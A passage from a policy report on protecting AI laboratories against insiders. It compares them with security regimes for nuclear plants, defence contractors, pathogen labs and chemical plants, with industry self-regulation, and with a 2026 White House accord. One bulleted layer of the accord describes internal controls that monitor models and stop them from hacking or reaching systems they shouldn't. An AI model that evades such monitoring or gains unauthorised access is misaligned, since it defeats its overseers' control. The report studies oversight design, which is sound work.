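The NRC can also tighten the rules quickly. According to NRC's *Access Authorization*, it told operators to be more alert about access three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) reports that the NRC ordered new access controls in January 2003 and finished approving operators' rewritten plans in October 2004. The NRC kept the details secret, as Anthropic does with parts of its own controls, but NRC inspectors could read them. The public rule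 came later, and eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* gives operators until 31 March 2010 to comply.

A separate NRC regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, covers plants that hold weapons-usable material. Their operators must identify every job in which someone could steal the material or commit sabotage, including "by directing or coercing any individual" to help. These include the jobs of managers who can change security procedures, and anyone who holds one of these jobs needs a federal clearance. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires anything similar of the people who run AI laboratories.

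The NRC can fine an operator more than $350,000 a day for each violation, ban individuals from the industry and shut a plant. Wilfully breaking its security rules is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or 20 if the person meant to injure the United States. An employee who breaks such a rule on the chief executive's orders can't use the company's permission as a defence.

The record is mixed. In 1979, before today's access rules, two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured caustic soda over new fuel, saying they wanted to expose lax security. Sharif Mobley passed the later checks and worked as a labourer at several plants between 2002 and 2008. Yemen arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. The NRC found no sign that he had harmed a plant, and he may have become a militant only after he was hired.

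Inspectors can also rely too heavily on the company. In 2007 the NRC received a tip that guards were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It passed the tip to the operator, Exelon, which found nothing. Months later a television station broadcast a guard's video of his sleeping colleagues, and the NRC fined Exelon $65,000.

Commercial pressure affects the regulator too. In late 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio persuaded the NRC to let it postpone a shutdown for a safety inspection. The inspection found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the company money. Juries later convicted two men of misleading the NRC in company reports they had worked on, and the company paid more than $33 million in penalties. Staff at an AI laboratory who hide a danger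 from the public have usually not reported anything to a regulator, so there is no false statement to prosecute.

Operators also review one another through an industry body. In some states they can recover security costs through regulated electricity prices, which no AI laboratory can do.

### Defence contractors with clearances

To apply for a security clearance, a company needs a federal agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a particular piece of classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then investigates the company's owners, foreign ties and management under the National Industrial Security Program.

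The company's most senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all hold clearances. Other directors must get clearances or formally give up access to classified material. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government may require a board led by American citizens it has approved. A chief executive whom the government would not trust with the secrets therefore can't run the company in the ordinary way, whereas an AI laboratory's chief executive needs no approval from outside the laboratory.

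Since November 2016 each cleared company has also had to run an insider-threat programme. It must appoint a senior official, train staff, combine warning signs from personnel, security and computer records, monitor its classified systems and report serious concerns to the government. DCSA inspects the programme. The company can't loosen these duties, but it can often charge much of their cost to its government contracts.

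The main sanction against the company is loss of work. DCSA can suspend a facility's clearance, which prevents new classified contracts, or revoke it, which usually ends the existing ones. That could ruin a small supplier, but the threat is much less credible against a large one. Booz Allen Hamilton kept its classified business even though it had employed both Snowden in 2013 and Harold Martin, whom the FBI arrested three years later. Martin had taken classified files home for about two decades while working for a series of contractors.

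Private firms have also done much of the government's vetting, with poor results in at least one case. USIS, which re-examined Snowden's background in 2011, was the largest supplier of such investigations. The Justice Department accused it of passing off at least 665,000 incomplete investigations as finished. In a 2015 settlement, the company gave up at least $30 million in payments it said the government owed it. USIS had an incentive to work quickly, as does an AI laboratory with an impatient training team.

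Part of this system already applies to AI laboratories. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Laboratory employees who do classified work must follow the same vetting, reporting and monitoring rules as other clearance holders. Contracts can also require laboratories to protect unclassified defence information and to undergo a federal security assessment for cloud services. Mitch and colleagues include both requirements in their study of security regimes.

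These duties protect the government's information and do not normally cover the company's own secrets. If a laboratory installs a model on a classified network, the government controls who can reach that copy. Only the company's controls protect an identical copy on the laboratory's commercial servers, and the engineer who maintains those servers may not need a clearance.

Mitch and colleagues point out that a security regime based on government purchasing would cover only developers that choose to sell to the government, and that strict terms could discourage them from doing so. The government can also use contracts to settle disputes unrelated to insider security. In early 2026, for example, the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

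### Pathogen laboratories

The US government keeps a list of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola, called select agents. Somewhat more than 200 American organisations have registered to hold them. Many are universities or public bodies, and others are private companies.

Nobody may have access to a listed agent until the FBI has completed a security risk assessment. The applicant sends in a form and fingerprints, and the FBI checks whether she belongs to a group that Congress has barred. The barred groups include people with a conviction or pending charge for a serious crime, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Approval lasts up to three years.

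Unlike a clearance investigation, this assessment involves little judgement and doesn't try to predict how someone will behave. But under it, the law requires a private employer to exclude people on grounds, such as nationality, that the employer could seldom use by choice. The FBI also checks anyone who owns or controls a private laboratory. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must itself assess each person's suitability and keep reassessing it.

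Possessing a listed agent without registering is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if nobody stole it. The government can also fine a laboratory or stop its work. In 2007 officials suspended all research on listed agents at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis and that others had been exposed to another infection. An advocacy group had discovered the unreported cases through a records request. The university paid $1 million.

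Congress passed the present system in 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people the previous autumn. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked for the government and kept his access for years after the new checks began. He had a history of psychiatric treatment, but the FBI assessment covers commitment to an institution, not treatment.

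All American pathogen laboratories are subject to the same list of dangerous agents, though foreign ones are not. Some laboratories destroyed their samples instead of registering. Unlike a pathogen laboratory, which can't take anthrax off the list, an AI laboratory can decide what counts as a dangerous model.

### Chemical plants after July 2023

The chemical industry comes closest to an experiment in removing state authority. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program. Plants that held certain amounts of any of more than 300 chemicals had to report them. The department screened more than 40,000 sites and rated about 3,200 as high-risk. The high-risk sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors visited them about every two years.

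Each high-risk plant also had to run four background checks on people with unescorted access to restricted areas, according to *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 12(iv)* from the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). One check was for terrorist ties, which a company can't do alone because only the government can search its terrorist watchlist. CISA began this screening at the riskiest plants in December 2015 and extended it to the rest in July 2019.

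The US law on chemical plant security needed renewal by 27 July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend it, according to C&EN's *US chemical plant security law expires in Senate dispute*, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. His speech, in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), is close to the argument that AI laboratories need no regulator. He said companies want to protect their investments, insurers made them build fences long before 2001, and large firms like regulations because small ones can't afford them. He offered to let the bill through if the Senate attached an unrelated measure on duplicate federal programmes, but the bill's sponsor refused. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported his prediction that "nobody will notice". He asked whether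 anyone thought companies would "run out and tear down their fence".

In a January 2024 survey by the industry's main trade association, 96 per cent of member companies supported restoring the law, according to the American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism*. The head of a distributors' association, 98 per cent of whose members are small businesses, said that many of them wanted it too, according to 3E's *Amid Security Concerns, Chemical Industry and Government Unite for CFATS Reinstatement*, so Paul's view that regulation protects large firms may not explain the support. Companies valued the watchlist check, and a common federal rule spared them from following different rules in different states. They may also have preferred a rule that bound their rivals, an assurance that AI laboratories in a race lack.

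Inspections and watchlist checks stopped at once. Murray (2023), who ran chemical security at the agency, described the first four months in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. Inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps on more than a third of visits. Plants had been submitting about 9,000 names a month, so about 36,000 people had gone unscreened. She estimated that at least 200 more plants had acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better security. Murray was campaigning to restore her own programme, but the inspection and name figures come from its records.

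Her claim that the checks would probably have caught someone by then is plausible. The programme screened about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. At that rate, the 36,000 unscreened people would have included about one person on the watchlist, and the number would reach about nine by November 2026. People on the watchlist are under official suspicion but aren't necessarily guilty, and the department hasn't said that any of the 13 planned an attack.

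The checks were also cheap. The agency spent about $500,000 a year on them, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. That was roughly a dollar for each person screened by the end, not counting what the companies spent.

The programme has not returned. Coyle predicted this in *CFATS is Dead*, before Paul became chair of the responsible Senate committee in January 2025. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* found that nothing had replaced it. The agency still offers voluntary advice, but it has stopped most site assessments, and its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 financial years.

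GAO urged the agency to let companies submit names voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security refused in August 2026, citing privacy, legal and cost concerns and the need to let people challenge a result. Mitch and colleagues' proposal for simple pass-or-fail screening of AI staff would raise the same problems. The government has declined to offer chemical companies a voluntary version of a service it had run for nearly eight years, which makes a new one for AI laboratories look less likely.

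The lapse has serious flaws as a natural experiment. Nobody appears to have used chemicals from one of these plants in an attack since 2023, but such attacks were already so rare that three years without one prove little. The agency told GAO it had not assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO tried to use the old inspection records but found them too unreliable, because the agency no longer maintains them properly. The lapse therefore also removed the best way to measure its own effects. Other federal safety and security rules stayed in force, and the staff cuts of 2025 would have weakened support for the industry even without the lapse.

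In principle, a better comparison would be between inland chemical plants and similar plants at ports, many of which fall under separate maritime security rules that never lapsed. The difference would show how well companies maintain security when nobody checks, but inspectors can no longer enter inland plants without an invitation.

Paul was probably right about fences, which cost little to keep once a company has built them. He was wrong about the watchlist check, which depended on the government and which companies missed at once. The uncertain cases are controls that a company can run alone but must pay for every day, such as guards, complete background checks and monitored alarms. Even when the law was in force, inspectors found plants with missing background checks and unmonitored alarms, and nobody knows whether such gaps have since become more common. Requiring a second approver for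 model weights is a similar control, and its daily cost to an AI laboratory is probably much higher.

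## Whether contracts, audits and industry bodies can replace state force

Private ordering means rules that private parties make and enforce through contract, membership, certification or reputation. People who work in an industry usually understand it better than officials. They can also rewrite a rule in weeks, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took more than two years to revise its security rules. And they can punish cheats without police or judges by refusing to deal with them. If AI laboratories could do the same, they might not need much of the state authority they lack.

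### Diamond dealers

Diamonds are easy to steal, experts disagree about their quality, and dealers hand them over on credit. Credit Slips' *Commerce Without Law* (2017), a review of a book on the trade, points out that in theory dealers would constantly break their contracts.

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), legal scholar Lisa Bernstein's study of New York's Diamond Dealers Club, is the classic explanation of why diamond dealers rarely took disputes to court. Members agree to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who are dealers themselves and decide quickly and in private. The club can fine or expel a member who goes to court instead. If a dealer ignores an award, the club announces it in its trading hall and tells diamond exchanges abroad, and other dealers stop giving him credit.

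The club's pressure works as long as dealers expect to trade with the same people for decades, know at once when a customer hasn't paid, and lose their living if expelled. The state still has a small part, because New York courts will enforce an award if that pressure fails.

Bernstein later found a similar system in the American cotton trade, where it had lasted since the mid-1800s. Members generally complied with arbitration awards promptly. Penalties could be mild, such as refusing to deal with someone for a set period or spreading a little gossip before trading with him again.

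The diamond system has since weakened. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that dealers have lost trust in one another and confidence in their arbitrators. In *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation*, he describes how cheaper labour in India displaced Western merchants and how De Beers, the largest diamond company, began selling directly to consumers. The threat of exclusion from the club is much weaker when diamonds are no longer traded through it.

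### Reactors, brokers and payment cards

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' fear that one more bad accident could close everyone's reactors. Teams of engineers, some on loan from other operators, inspect each plant for about two weeks and grade it. The institute shows the grades to the companies' chief executives at a closed meeting, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums.

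In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. Early in 1988 the institute's president told the owner's directors that top management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left. This is the best precedent for a private body helping to remove insiders at the top of a company, but it worked only after the regulator had closed the plant. Rees concluded that the institute's influence depended on the commission, because a company that ignored its peers could expect the regulator to act next.

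The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The rules it administers resemble insider controls at a laboratory, but go further:

- Firms must send the fingerprints of directors, officers and most staff for an FBI check.
- Most firms must insure themselves against theft by their own employees.
- When a broker leaves, the firm must file the reason within 30 days.
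- Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record.

FINRA's authority rests on federal law. Congress set up the system in 1938, firms that deal with the public must join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, so its real power is to exclude people from the business, which it can do because the law keeps non-members out.

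Exclusion is also milder in practice than it sounds. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) tracked American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found work at another firm within a year, even though their misconduct was on the public record. An AI laboratory, by contrast, doesn't have to tell anyone why it dismissed an engineer.

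The payment-card standard relies least on the state. Visa, Mastercard and three other networks wrote it, and no federal law requires shops to follow it. It limits who can see card numbers and calls for logs of who viewed them and background checks on staff. The networks enforce it through banks. If a shop falls short, the networks can fine its bank, which passes the cost on to the shop, and the shop can lose the right to take cards.

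Mitch and colleagues argue that even this payment card standard depends on powers that government has authorised. They say the same of the security rules for the electricity grid, and there the claim is plainly true, because a 2005 statute lets a federal commission approve the body that enforces those rules. The claim looks too strong for cards. A few states, including Nevada, have written the standard into law, but the card networks get most of their power from shops' need to take cards.

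The results are uneven. Verizon, which assesses companies against the payment card security standard, reported that only 27.9 per cent of the organisations it examined in 2019 had stayed fully compliant between annual assessments. Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, weeks before hackers began stealing 40 million card numbers from it. Banks did discover the theft, however. When customers report fraud, a bank can check where they all shopped and trace the leak to one company.

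### Promises without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme set rules for companies but had no real penalty for breaking them. The industry's main American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and required members to adopt codes of practice on safety and pollution. At first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association does not appear to have expelled anyone for ignoring them.

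*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

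*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared the plants of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with similar plants outside it, up to 2001. It estimated that joining raised toxic air emissions by about 16 per cent. The study was not a randomised experiment, and pollution differs from security. Still, a weak member could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for improvements, and a laboratory that signed an industry code could do the same.

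*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see whether those that promised to audit themselves then complied better. Plants were more likely to improve when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made the promise without a direct threat. Plants with poor records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can help enforcement but cannot replace it.

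### What laboratories lack

| | How others learn of a breach | Cost of exclusion | State support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond dealers | The unpaid dealer complains | Livelihood | Courts, seldom needed |
| Reactor operators | Peers inspect the plant | Higher premiums and the regulator's attention | A regulator that can close the plant |
| Brokers | Inspections, complaints and public records | The right to do business | Statute and a federal commission |
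| Shops that take cards | Banks trace fraud | Card sales | Contract law and some state laws |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company's own account | Little | None behind the codes |
| AI laboratories | Mostly from staff, or from the company itself | Little | No approval of insider controls |

If a laboratory stops requiring a second person to approve access to model weights, nobody outside it immediately loses money. Even if a stolen copy turns up later, there may be no evidence of which laboratory's engineer took it. An industry body that relied on complaints would therefore receive very few, and it would need inspectors with access to logs.

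Laboratories also don't depend on one another as dealers do. A dealer who loses his reputation has nobody to buy from, but a laboratory that left an industry body would keep its customers, chips and staff, and might gain on its rivals by dropping a slow control. With so few firms at the frontier, losing even one could discredit the body, making its threat to expel anyone less believable.

Mitch and colleagues note that a body overseeing only a few developers could deal with each directly and tailor its checks. Six chief executives could also meet to compare grades, as reactor operators do. But those operators fear that the public will blame all of them for one operator's accident, and they already have to admit a government inspector.

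Cloud providers and chip makers are better placed to act as the card networks do, because a laboratory without computing power can't train models. They could make insider controls a condition of supply. But Google develops its own models, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested in laboratories, so these companies would be judging their competitors or their own investments.

### The White House accord

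On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord fits on one page. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sets out its four layers:

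- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining access to systems they shouldn't reach.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the work.

No layer deals specifically with employees who steal weights or executives who misuse a model. A board committee and an auditor could examine both, but only if the companies gave them that job.

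According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open whether the steps should become law "over time". The signatories met one of the two conditions in Short and Toffel's study, since they made their promises without a direct threat, but nobody was going to inspect them.

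In July 2023, seven firms promised in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to invest in safeguards against insider threats to unreleased weights. More companies signed later, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than they described, but outsiders had no way to check.

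The administration has since pressed for progress. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. He told CNBC in October that the task force's first meeting had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Companies that miss these deadlines face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

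### Auditors, insurers and the Frontier Model Forum

The accord does not define who may audit a laboratory or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that a firm might audit controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave the worst risks out of the audit.

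A field experiment in India shows how much it matters who pays auditors. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's regulator on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Laboratories could set up a similar pool, but the researchers had a regulator that could order factories to take part.

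California enacted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring report. The legislature had developed the idea in two bills. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with the state, barred some conflicts of interest and let people report auditors' misconduct. A licence gives the state a sanction that auditors would fear, the loss of their trade, but it does not by itself oblige a laboratory to have its insider controls audited. Illinois requires safety audits. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and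 colleagues, 2026).

Auditors also need standards to audit against. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's security levels 2 to 4 with five existing sets of standards and found several gaps. Two of them concern people at the top. No detailed standard covers vetting investors and other influential people, or putting preventing leaks ahead of a company's other goals.

Insurers could charge careless laboratories higher premiums, as they do with nuclear reactors. But ordinary policies against employee theft cover money and goods and usually exclude copied secrets, and Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be uninsurable. Insurers cannot use premiums to discourage carelessness if they refuse to provide cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has a certificate for AI agents, which an accountants' association now offers alongside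 its standard security audit. Desai says the certificate includes new tests every quarter. It may help businesses that buy AI agents, but the tests she describes do not assess a laboratory's staff.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing laboratories have to the nuclear operators' institute. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members share research and, under a 2025 agreement, information about threats and vulnerabilities. This could alert one laboratory to methods a spy used at another. The forum does not grade its members or publish their lapses, and it has no power to punish them.

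### RAND's comparison of four approaches

Mitch and colleagues rate four ways to make laboratories secure. They define security broadly, to cover theft, misuse and tampering by outsiders or insiders.

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Sparing industry the burden | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | Low | The law would cover every high-risk developer, and a regulator could inspect, fine or suspend it |
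| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | It would cover only developers that want federal business |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High | Standards would have to be mild enough to attract members |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High | Companies would choose their own practices |

The industry body they imagine would send in accredited auditors, keep a public register of certified models and withdraw certificates from developers that failed to fix problems. Its main sanction would be bad publicity, which the authors suspect would deter some companies from joining. But they think engineers from the industry might choose controls that cost less and work better, and companies might take rules more seriously if they had written them. Under a government regulator, companies might do only the minimum needed to comply, and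 the government might lack the expertise to keep its rules current.

The ratings are judgements based on seven American security regimes, interviews and published research, not measurements. They are also slightly inconsistent, since the summary gives industry certification the best mark for low burden on companies, while a later table rates its burden as moderate. The security ranking of the first three approaches seems well founded, because each step down the table lets more developers opt out. The government approach deserves its high marks only if Congress passes a law and then funds enough skilled inspectors.

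### When the state is the weak point

Governments can also undermine insider controls. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, one of the accord's signatories, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. According to Lau and colleagues, he had admitted an affair with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Eleven days later the board took him back, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to do so. Huang says there is no evidence that anyone diverted chips, and an independent panel had not finished its inquiry.

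Nvidia then announced that its new compliance chief would report to Huang and the board, dropping a plan to have the role report through a committee, according to *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). In this case a private board had been ready to exclude an insider, and the government helped him return.

Officials can lose their independence. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A laboratory on good terms with the president might expect gentler treatment. Oversight can also miss fraud. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from a firm that both FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw. The commission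 had received six substantive complaints about him over 16 years.

Regulation may also protect large companies from small ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies could use safety rules to build a "moat", according to Baker Botts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were already unhappy in August, when the government kept its rulebook for advanced models private after meeting the largest companies. An industry body run by the largest laboratories could also protect them from smaller competitors, with less public scrutiny.

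### Antitrust limits on joint action

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, even those made for good reasons. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers say the companies may not replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. No court has yet decided whether the companies agreed to anything.

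Dario Amodei foresaw the legal risk and, in the essay that prompted the lawsuit, asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for an agreement among engineers not to compete on price. The engineers had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. An agreement to slow down research is open to the same objection. An agreement that each laboratory will require two people to approve access to weights carries much less antitrust risk, because it barely affects what customers can buy. Crowell & Moring nevertheless warn that the accord's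 promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" may raise antitrust concerns.

The government can remove much of this antitrust risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court shielded an exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because a federal commission supervised them. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence when they act under a voluntary national defence agreement that the government has approved and monitors. Amodei's waiver might therefore not need a new statute, though officials would have to sponsor the agreement and attend its meetings.

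Joint action against individual insiders would be harder to defend. In 2010 the Justice Department stopped Apple, Google and other technology companies from agreeing not to recruit one another's staff, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. If laboratories agreed never to hire anyone another had dismissed for a security breach, they would invite a similar suit and claims from people a former employer had unfairly accused. FINRA can keep a shared record of brokers' misconduct because Congress requires it to.
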